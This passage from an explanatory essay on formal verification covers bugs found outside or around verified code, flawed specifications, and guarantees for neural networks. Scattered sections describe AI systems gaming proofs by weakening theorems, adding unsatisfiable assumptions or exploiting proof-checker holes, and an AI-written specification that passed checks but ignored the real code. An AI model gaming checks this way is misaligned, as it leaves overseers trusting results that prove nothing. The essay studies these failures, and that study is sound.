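Other mistakes in Verdi's interface code were just as ordinary. The code used spaces and newlines to separate commands but allowed those characters inside arguments, so a client could smuggle several commands into one request. When saving a snapshot of its data, it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data.

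IronFleet had no bugs in its interface code and had the fewest unverified components. Its build program, however, stopped reading the verifier's report at the line that gave the number of errors. Prover crashes appeared further down, so after a crash the build program would accept any code, including code that asserted a falsehood. The published package contained mismatched library files that caused this kind of crash.

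Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no protocol bugs, though they searched specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the presence of protocol bugs in all four suggests that proof helped.

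The researchers explain that a mistake in a verified component survives only if the specification or the verifier contains a second mistake that happens to hide it. Interface code has no such second check, but it is usually short, often a few hundred lines, so it is easy to test. The researchers built tests that skip the verified code and detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

One of the eight Verdi bugs is hard to classify. If a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server called a function to assemble the missing entries, and the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. Verdi's tools had generated this function from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug as an interface bug because the proof doesn't account for memory limits and the function is correct without them, but an administrator whose servers have all crashed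 might reasonably call it a bug in the verified code.

### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code does. In 2011 Yang and his co-workers tested 11 compilers on randomly generated C programs, looking for compiler crashes and compiled programs that gave wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues report that the tests found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The other ten compilers averaged about 31 each, so CompCert's total was low but not remarkably so. The location of the bugs is better evidence of the proof's effect than their number. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post about a later case, the tests found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages. They did find bugs in the front end, which reads the C code and was unverified at the time.

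Kang and colleagues later found a flaw in the verified part as well. One of CompCert's axioms, which the proof assumed to be true, was false in practice, and a programmer could exploit it to make a compiled program compute an unexpected result (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). Böhme also describes how Bognar and colleagues attacked two processor designs with security proofs, both of which protect a program from the rest of the machine. They identified nine assumptions, such as that all components use keys of the same size, and used each one in a successful attack.

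A compiler can also satisfy its theorem and still undo a security measure. Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros just before it ends. Nothing reads that memory again, so an optimising compiler may delete the overwriting as wasted work. The compiled program gives the same output as the source, as the theorem guarantees, but the key stays in memory. D'Silva and colleagues, whom Böhme cites, identified several optimisations that preserve a program's behaviour in this sense but weaken its security.

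Böhme's survey lists nine obstacles to reliable claims about security. Some concern the choice of properties, others the model, and others people and institutions. The last group includes an infinite regress, in which engineers verify a program because they don't trust it but then have to trust the verifier, the compiler and whatever those depend on. Böhme concludes that developers should treat a proof as one step in a cycle. They verify the system, invite people to attack the real system, update the model to include any successful attack, repair the system, and verify it again. SSH went through roughly this process over twenty years, though nobody organised it. Böhme still considers proof worthwhile, and ranks CompCert and seL4 among the most secure systems ever built.

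### A compression program in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs and have a computer check them. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, used Anthropic's Claude Code to write lean-zip, a library for compressing files, together with proofs about it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with the AI. The main theorem is simple. For any data x below a size limit of about a gigabyte,

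*decompress(compress(x)) = x.*

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip over a weekend that April. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, which is remarkable for a kind of software that has had many. It found two bugs outside the verified code.

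The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, because each array needs a 24-byte header. Arithmetic on a 64-bit computer wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, and the runtime reserves 23 bytes for an array that it treats as having room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. Data read into the array then overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker could cause this with a 156-byte ZIP file that gives a false size for its contents. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that point, so it affected much more than lean-zip.

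The other bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives. The code requested as much memory as the file's declared size, without first checking that size as the ordinary unzip program does, and crashed. No theorem covered this code. The main theorem would not have helped, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can build a file by hand.

The post's title suggests that the proof failed. Its text is fairer and calls the absence of memory errors the more remarkable result. But the post also describes the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code", although that program included the archive reader. Its author knows verification well and had the source code open, but still misjudged at first which code the proof covered. Slides from Lean (2026) in June still said that an AI had "proved the code correct", above an updated version of the theorem.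 The slide did not mention that the theorem does not cover the archive reader.

Two later discoveries concerned the software that checks Lean proofs. In July, according to Openwall (2026), someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's core checker and an independently written checker, Nanoda, both accepted it. Three days later a programmer traced the result to a bug in Lean's checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another bug that made a bogus proof of that theorem appear checked in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. People built both false proofs on purpose, so the proofs give little reason to doubt lean-zip's theorem. The bugs matter more when whoever supplies a proof has a motive to cheat. Fonseca and colleagues had already said that the tools' correctness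 becomes more important in that case.

### The dispute over libcrux

Once someone looked, it was easy to establish which parts of lean-zip were verified, but people argued publicly about what counted as verified in libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in some sources). Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, began the argument on 5 February 2026 with *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*. He quoted Cryspen's claims that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance", and reported bugs in it and in related Cryspen libraries.

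One of these bugs was in hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key. It derived the nonce for each message from a 32-bit counter. According to RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories for Rust, the counter silently returned to zero after 2³² operations and the nonces began to repeat. Nonce reuse also made KRACK possible. RustSec lists the bug as critical, with a score of 9.3. The danger to ordinary users was smaller than that score suggests, because a connection sending 1,000 messages a second would take about 50 days to reach the limit.

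Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He acknowledged two recent bugs, one his own mistake in fallback code for certain processors and the other in an unverified wrapper. He also stressed the need to be precise about guarantees and said that Cryspen had started revising its documentation.

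Bhargavan supported his case with the record of HACL*, an older verified library that he helped develop and that is used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C handle differences between platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1 per cent of the library. This is a developer's account of his own project, but outsiders have had good opportunities to find bugs because the code runs in a major browser.

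Bhargavan had also said that Cryspen would be very interested to hear of a bug that verification should have caught. Kobeissi answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, the lattice-based encryption standard.

The first is a wrong constant. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to d bits and later expands them again. Expanding x means working out 3329x/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Computers often divide by discarding the remainder, so a programmer who wants proper rounding adds half the divisor first:

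*(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ, discarding the remainder.*

The specification added 1664, which is right for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gives 1664 ÷ 2 = 832, but the correct answer is 0. Kobeissi slightly overstates the error when he writes that the specification is wrong on every input for all five values of d he lists, because for d = 11 it is right on about two thirds of inputs.

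The second error was a missing step in the encryption specification, which as a result added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in a single bit.

The code that users ran was correct in all of these places. If anyone had tried to finish proving that it matched the specification, the proof would have failed and exposed the specification's wrong constant. Kobeissi argues that a completed proof would only have shown the code correct against a wrong definition, but correct code cannot be proved to match a definition it disagrees with.

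The false lemma had gone unchecked because the build system told the proof checker to accept some modules without checking them. It skipped the lemma's module by default because the module was slow to verify, and Kobeissi found no setting in the repository that turned the check on. The project's status page nevertheless had "yes" in all three columns for that module, including the one for correctness, while a comment at the top of the module's file gave its status as "Lax". Bhargavan had written that every change had to pass reverification of all the code before Cryspen accepted it. Kobeissi's account is more convincing on this point because he quotes the lines of the build file that skip the check.

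Bhargavan's statement can still be defended if "code" means the program that runs and "verified" means the modules whose proofs the build checks. But a user who consulted the status page would have thought that more modules were verified.

### What came out later about libcrux

Five days after Bhargavan's reply, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported faults in the code for ML-DSA, the signature standard. In two places the running code departed from the standard, and Cryspen fixed both in early March. A later addition to the post described a wrong specification of multiplication, which made some of the proofs' axioms false. A false axiom is worse than a wrong constant in an unfinished proof, because a proof checker will accept any conclusion that follows from the axiom.

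Kobeissi collected the findings in *Verification Theatre* (2026), his name for the gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they actually verified. The current version lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specification or proof code. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types and finds all five in both libcrux and the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and in whether they run the proofs automatically. He recommends doing both, among other practices.

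Both sides have commercial interests. Cryspen sells services for high-assurance software, and Symbolic Software sells audits and has since released a rival to hpke-rs. Kobeissi says that Cryspen blocked his firm's account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient. The technical findings don't depend on who behaved better, and Cryspen's advisories for hpke-rs and libcrux credit Kobeissi with first reporting several of the bugs, including the repeating counter.

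Cryspen also changed how it reports problems. In its *Security Policy*, the company promises to publish an advisory, starting in February 2026, for every release that fixes a bug. The policy describes libcrux as still "pre-release" and appears on a page for users under the heading "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library".

### Doubts about the translation tool

In April, Kobeissi examined hax, the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust programs into F*, a language for writing proofs. If the translation changes a program's meaning, a valid proof in F* may not apply to the Rust code. *Verification Facade* (2026) describes five short programs that Kobeissi wrote to exploit such mistranslations. The programs are demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux.

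Three of the five passed full checking. In one, the code sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line tells hax to assume the bit is clear. The translated program then contains a contradiction, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the proof checker accepts every later claim in that function. Another program rotates strings of bits, as many ciphers do. The proof library declares the rotation operation without defining what it does, so F* can't distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15.

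These gaps differ in seriousness. Someone has to write a false assumption into the code, and a reviewer can search for the lines that state assumptions. Standard tests would catch a cipher that rotated by the wrong amount.

Kobeissi's complaint about loops is weaker. To prove that a loop ends, a programmer supplies a quantity that decreases on each pass. If the programmer supplies none, hax uses the constant 0, and the checker must prove that 0 is less than 0. Kobeissi writes that this silently prevents any verification of the loop. But Cryspen had explained in a tutorial that the default "always fails and results in errors", so a developer who runs the full check sees the failure. The two demonstrations that used such loops did fail full checking, although Kobeissi attributes this to an unrelated limitation of F*. The danger arises when developers respond to the failure by exempting the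 module from checking, as he says they do in practice. He also accepts, in *The Verification Facade*, that hax provides "genuine verification" for simpler code, such as loops that run a fixed number of times.

Cryspen's later writing is more explicit about the boundary of verification. *Core-models*, a post on the hax blog, opens with "Verification has to be scoped" and names three components that users must trust: hax's models of Rust's standard library, the hand-written definitions beneath them, and the translation itself. Cryspen now tests the models against the real library, though it says it doesn't yet know how well this prevents errors that would make a proof unsound. In *hax 0.4* (2026), it also moved its newer translation, into Lean, to Aeneas, a tool Kobeissi had named as an example of the approach needed to fix two of the gaps. The F* translation still uses the older engine.

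### How much credit the proofs deserve

Proof was probably not the only reason verified code did better in these cases. Developers tend to verify the parts with a clean mathematical description, such as a protocol or a cipher, and leave out the parts that deal with networks, disks and old processors. Interface code might therefore have more bugs per line even if nobody had proved anything. CompCert is the best evidence against this explanation. Yang's team ran the same kind of test on CompCert and other compilers that do the same job, and found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages. The unverified distributed systems are further evidence, since they had bugs in their protocols, the part that verification had protected in the verified systems.

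However, the benefit to a user depends on the whole package, and some of the worst bugs, such as the repeating nonces in hpke-rs, were in code without proofs. Someone choosing a library needs to know which modules have proofs, which properties those proofs cover and whether the build still checks them. Finding this out for libcrux meant comparing a status page with a build file, and the two disagreed.

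Recent work has extended verification to more of the system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it or a translation from Rust. They cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the method that keeps changing its keys. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. Reporting that number lets reviewers see how much they would have to read, which is far more than HACL*'s 1,800 lines of unverified C. The subtitle, "Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level", is broader than the result, because the security of any messaging app,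 including Signal, depends on more than its protocol.

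## Specifications that say less than intended

Anyone who relies on the libsignal proofs still has to trust their specification, because a proof checker checks only that each step of a proof follows, not that the theorem is the intended one. A theorem that requires too little of a program is usually easier to prove than the right one, so this kind of mistake tends to go unnoticed.

### A specification for sorting

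Suppose a programmer wants a verified routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies its output like this:

*for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].*

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no positions i and j, so nothing can violate the condition, and the proof takes one line. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix this, because the program could return a list of zeros. Requiring every output item to appear somewhere in the input still lets [3, 1, 2] become [1, 1, 1]. The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

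*for every value v, v occurs as many times in the output as in the input.*

With both clauses, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output, but a list of records can have several. If the routine sorts people by age, two people aged 30 can come out in either order, and a user who had already sorted them by name may want them to stay in alphabetical order.

The two clauses also don't restrict how the program reaches its answer. It could try every arrangement of the list until it finds one in ascending order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. The program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger. If the theorem covers only runs that finish, the program could run forever. A programmer can add a clause to rule out each of these behaviors, but only after thinking of it.

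### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

Most specifications have the form "if the input satisfies P, then the output satisfies Q". Binary search, for example, works only on sorted lists, so P is "the list is sorted". An if-then statement is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if P can never be true, the statement is true for every Q. Logicians call such a statement vacuous.

Suppose someone adds assumptions to make a proof easier and ends up with both "the list has at most 10 items" and "the list has more than 20 items". These contradict each other, so any claim Q can now be proved by contradiction. Assuming that Q is false leads to a contradiction, the one already in the assumptions, so Q must be true. The checker accepts this proof because the logic is valid.

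Real contradictions are harder to spot. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. They gave it a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number, but 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the assumption could never be true, the false step became a provable theorem. When the step gave the correct answer, 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

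A reviewer can rule out contradictory assumptions by finding one example that satisfies all of them. Using a prover to search for a contradiction is a weaker check, because the prover may miss one that exists.

The false axioms in libcrux were serious because an inconsistent axiom undermines every theorem that depends on it, while a contradictory assumption undermines only one. The Ethereum Foundation lists the four explicit axioms behind a set of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, so anyone who doubts the proofs can start there. One of the axioms states that a channel between a simulated processor and its host is switched off.

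### The "provably correct" leftpad programs

A theorem can have sensible assumptions and still fail to guarantee what users want. Leftpad is a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, usually to align a column of entries on the right. Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, collects proofs of it in different proof systems in Let's Prove Leftpad. A typical specification, by Pearce (2018), takes a text s and a length n no smaller than that of s, and requires the result to have n elements, start with spaces, and end with a copy of s.

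Plant, in *breaking provably correct leftpad*, ran four of the verified programs on six short texts, padding each to 10 characters with hyphens. For comparison, Plant added an unverified version in the language Swift, which ChatGPT had written from a four-word prompt. The results for four of the texts show how many hyphens each program added:

| Text | Expected | Swift | Haskell and Lean | Java | Rust |
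|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treble clef | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| A Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| "résumé", each é stored as one unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "résumé", each é stored as e plus an accent | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Swift program gave the expected result all six times, while each verified program got at least three wrong. The results differ because the programs count different things. Unicode, the standard for representing text in computers, assigns numbers called code points to letters, accents and other marks, so one visible character may consist of several code points. Haskell and Lean count code points. Java counts 16-bit units, and a treble clef takes two. The Rust program, as Plant ran it, counted bytes. Plant admits that this was unfair to Rust, because converting the text another way would have given the same results as Haskell and Lean.

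Plant argued that at least one of the programs must be faulty, since they disagree. That would follow if they shared a specification, but each proof used its own language's definition of length, and each program can satisfy its own theorem. Wayne responded in October 2025 in the newsletter Computer Things, under the title *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025). The proofs establish that

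*length(leftpad(c, n, s)) = max(n, length(s)),*

where c is the padding character and each language supplies its own "length". Users want the result to take up n columns on the screen, or as many as s needs if that is more.

Counting visible characters, as Swift does, still doesn't give display width. Many emoji and Chinese characters take up two columns even in a fixed-width font, and Plant left them out because they would have spoiled the comparison. In proportional fonts, five capital Ms are wider than five vertical bars. A proof of visual alignment would need facts about fonts and about Unicode, whose core specification runs to 1,243 pages. Wayne notes that the property people want is sometimes too hard to prove and sometimes too hard to write down. Pearce's version avoids most of the trouble by accepting only ASCII, the basic English character set, so its theorem covers fewer texts but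 is much closer to what users want for the texts it does cover.

In a reply that Plant published, Wayne distinguished this kind of failure from a false assumption. The proofs assume enough memory to hold the output, but no computer has enough to pad "foo" to a length of 10³⁰⁰, so none of the verified programs can do it.

### When an AI writes the theorem as well as the proof

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary programming. He reasoned that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. That is a good argument if someone else has chosen the theorem. An AI that also writes the theorem has easier ways to get a result accepted. It can weaken the conclusion, add an assumption that nothing satisfies, or replace a complicated program with a simpler one and prove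 that one correct. The last kind of proof doesn't help anyone find bugs in the complicated parts.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, implements Raft, a protocol that keeps servers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

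Proof checkers have weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Their developers built them mainly for people who want to know whether a theorem is true. ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets users mark code as trusted, and a user who abuses this can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean can run arbitrary code while compiling a file. Early in 2026, the public issue tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of false statements.

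Some verification specialists warn that an AI trained to get proofs accepted may learn to use such holes. Others reply that proof checkers come closer to resisting an adversary than most software does, and that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than a basic difficulty. In January 2026 they could add that Lean's core checker had no known holes. They could no longer say this after the false proof in July, though programmers found the cause within days. Both sides agree that people should check what the theorem states.

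One precaution is for a person to write the main theorem with as little AI help as possible, then have the AI prove it. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, enforces this. It takes a trusted file that states the theorem without a proof and a second file with the AI's proof. It checks that both files state the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's core checker accepts the proof. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

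A fixed statement works best in mathematics, where the statement is often short and familiar. Few programs come with a ready-made statement of what they should do. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody has to read those lines to know what they prove, because the theorem fits on one line and Lean's library of mathematics already contained a version to compare it with.

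### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked six AI models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Each specification had two parts, a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, so it could go wrong in four ways. The researchers illustrate them with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is missing. The mistakes have different effects on a proof:

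| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input condition too strict | Excludes lists with repeated numbers | A program that fails on such lists can pass verification |
| Input condition too loose | Allows unsorted lists | A correct binary search fails verification |
| Output condition too loose | Accepts any position of the number, not only the first | A wrong program can pass |
| Output condition too strict | Never accepts −1 | A correct program fails |

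A strict input condition weakens a theorem, even though it sounds cautious, because the theorem doesn't cover the inputs that the condition excludes. In the extreme case, a contradictory assumption excludes every input.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the specifications on concrete inputs and outputs. Many of the tests came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break one another's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, partly because much of what they wrote did not compile.

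On about 19 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that passed every test with valid inputs and right answers, but failed at least one with an invalid input or a wrong answer. For Gemini the figure was under 5 per cent. Difficulty with the underlying problems doesn't explain most of the failures. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had a single right answer, the model solved 153 in Python.

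When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. A different model might have been a better judge.

The success rates could understate what these models can do, since each had only $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and stronger models have come out since. They could also be too high, because a specification can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong. Later researchers have tightened the tests. *VerusEval* (2026) gives a specification credit for rejecting a wrong answer only if it accepts the input, so an over-strict input condition can't earn points. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) checked whether models had changed the code or its conditions, which would mean they were trying to prove something different and possibly trivial.

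In the study that exposed Kimina's mistake, Cornish and colleagues measured how often AI systems turn a false claim into a true theorem. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had an AI alter each one to make it false. A panel of three models judged that this had worked for 97.8 per cent of the steps. Eight AI systems then translated the original and altered steps into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step should also be false, so another AI tried to prove or refute each translation.

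All four systems trained specially for translation often produced provable versions of false steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, had the highest rate of these errors on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training systems to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made these errors much less often. The test finds only some failures, because a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

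Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they cite similar results from other researchers. In one test, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Its translations compiled 89.5 per cent of the time and were faithful to the original mathematics 60.5 per cent of the time. In another, leading AI models described real systems in TLA+, a modelling language, and scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code.

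### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided most of the work of writing specifications by using tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Each library comes with small test programs that pass whatever bytes the fuzzer supplies to some of the library's functions, and a crash reveals a bug. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Claude turned the tests into theorems about all inputs up to a limit and proved them for 239 test programs from 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. One such theorem amounts to this:

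*For every input under 64 MB, this single-threaded RISC-V program, running with a fixed amount of memory on the modelled processor and Linux, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

The theorem covers one test program, not the whole library. A web browser might call functions that the test never calls, or call functions from several threads at once. The proof is about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors that most phones and PCs don't use. It therefore doesn't depend on the compiler, but it also doesn't carry over to code compiled for other processors. It is still good evidence about those versions, since a memory error in the source code would often have shown up in the RISC-V program too. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a proof about a complete program for x86, which is harder to model but much more common, in *Announcing Zellic's and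 V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

The theorem also doesn't require correct answers, except where an assertion in the test program checks them. A file reader that ignored its input and exited immediately could satisfy the theorem, much as the empty list satisfies the first sorting specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, which make software break its own rules, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A no-crash theorem would not rule out most of these bugs.

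The introduction to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) calls for ways to prove that code "is free of bugs" and suggests that formal verification could provide that guarantee. The post also has a section on limitations, and Keles praises it for stating what readers have to trust. But someone who reads only the introduction could wrongly conclude that the 123 libraries are free of bugs.

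The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that the project produced about 180 million lines of proof and also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem covers the patched version, not the one people had installed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. This is a much stronger kind of theorem, but it depends on a correct translation of the standard.

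### Reviewing specifications when proofs are cheap

The seL4 developers needed years of expert work to prove that their code met its specification. The no-crash property is much weaker, but proving it for 123 libraries in a few weeks still shows how much less work proofs now require. Keles argues that the effort behind a proof used to reassure readers. People who had spent years on a proof, and whose reputations depended on it, were unlikely to have proved something trivial, and other researchers reviewed the result and built on it. An AI can produce a trivial theorem and a valid proof of it in an afternoon, and nobody's reputation depends on the result.

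The specification now needs most of the attention. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove that the queue works, someone has to decide whether "works" means that it has no memory errors, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that threads never block one another. They also have to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory. The answers depend on what the queue is for, which may not be clear from the code.

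Reviewing a specification takes less work than reading a proof, and reviewers can test the specification before anyone tries to prove anything. A reviewer who tries the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [] will see within seconds that the one-clause sorting specification accepts a wrong answer. This works only if the reviewer thinks of a wrong answer that the specification accepts. Even leftpad had many proofs before Plant tried it on Hebrew. Codeforces has thousands of contestants looking for such answers, but no comparable group is looking for them for a requirement such as "does not harm people".

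## Guarantees for neural networks and the systems around them

Much of what people want from a neural network, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, is about as hard to specify as "does not harm people". Researchers therefore prove narrower properties that they can write down. Examples include guarantees for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an image classifier, a way of training models on private data, and an assistant that reads untrusted text.

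### ACAS Xu: one run of a network and a whole flight

ACAS Xu is an experimental system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance, direction and heading of the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

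Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements of this form about single networks:

*For every input in region X, the network's output satisfies Y.*

In one of them, X contains encounters in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and Y excludes "clear of conflict". This property held for all 42 networks they tested.

Their method, also called Reluplex, searches for an input in X that violates Y. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. Fixing which units output zero would leave only linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly, but there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to fix them. Reluplex avoids checking most of these by adjusting a tentative solution until every unit's rule holds, and it splits the problem into two cases only when a unit's rule keeps failing. If the search finishes without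 finding a violation, the property holds for every input in X, which testing could not establish. Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. The search also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. It ran out of time on a few questions.

Each of these theorems concerns a single run of a network. In flight the system runs every second, and the aircraft move between runs. A turn in the right direction can come too late, or later advisories can undo it. Engineers call an analysis of single runs open-loop, and one that includes the moving aircraft closed-loop. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories prevents collisions. That would be a claim about effects on the world, and proponents of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to prove such claims on a much larger scale.

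Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed-loop question for idealised flights. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. From every such state, they worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier positions and advisories could have led there. If they could trace a collision back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, beyond the system's range, they had a complete flight that ended in a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

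They found collisions within a minute. The same flights ended in collisions on the original networks, without rounding. In one collision, a slow aircraft meets a fast intruder. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft doesn't get clear in time. A proof that the network commands a turn would not have ruled out this collision. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

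Bak and Tran proved that no collision occurs when the aircraft's own speed is limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the version with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof does not strictly exclude a collision between checks.

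The collisions don't show that the system does more harm than good. No such system can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it, and an earlier study with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. But random simulation rarely finds the dangerous flights. Bak and Tran repeatedly simulated batches of 1.5 million random flights in which the vertical gap was closing, and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch.

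ACAS Xu remains a standard success story for network verification. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on the 2017 method, cites it as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. That is a fair assessment of the technique, but a reader who knows only that researchers "verified" a collision-avoidance network will probably assume that it avoids collisions.

### Networks in real numbers and networks on chips

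A theorem about a network usually treats its weights and outputs as real numbers, which makes the network an idealised part, like a random oracle. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because the computer can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

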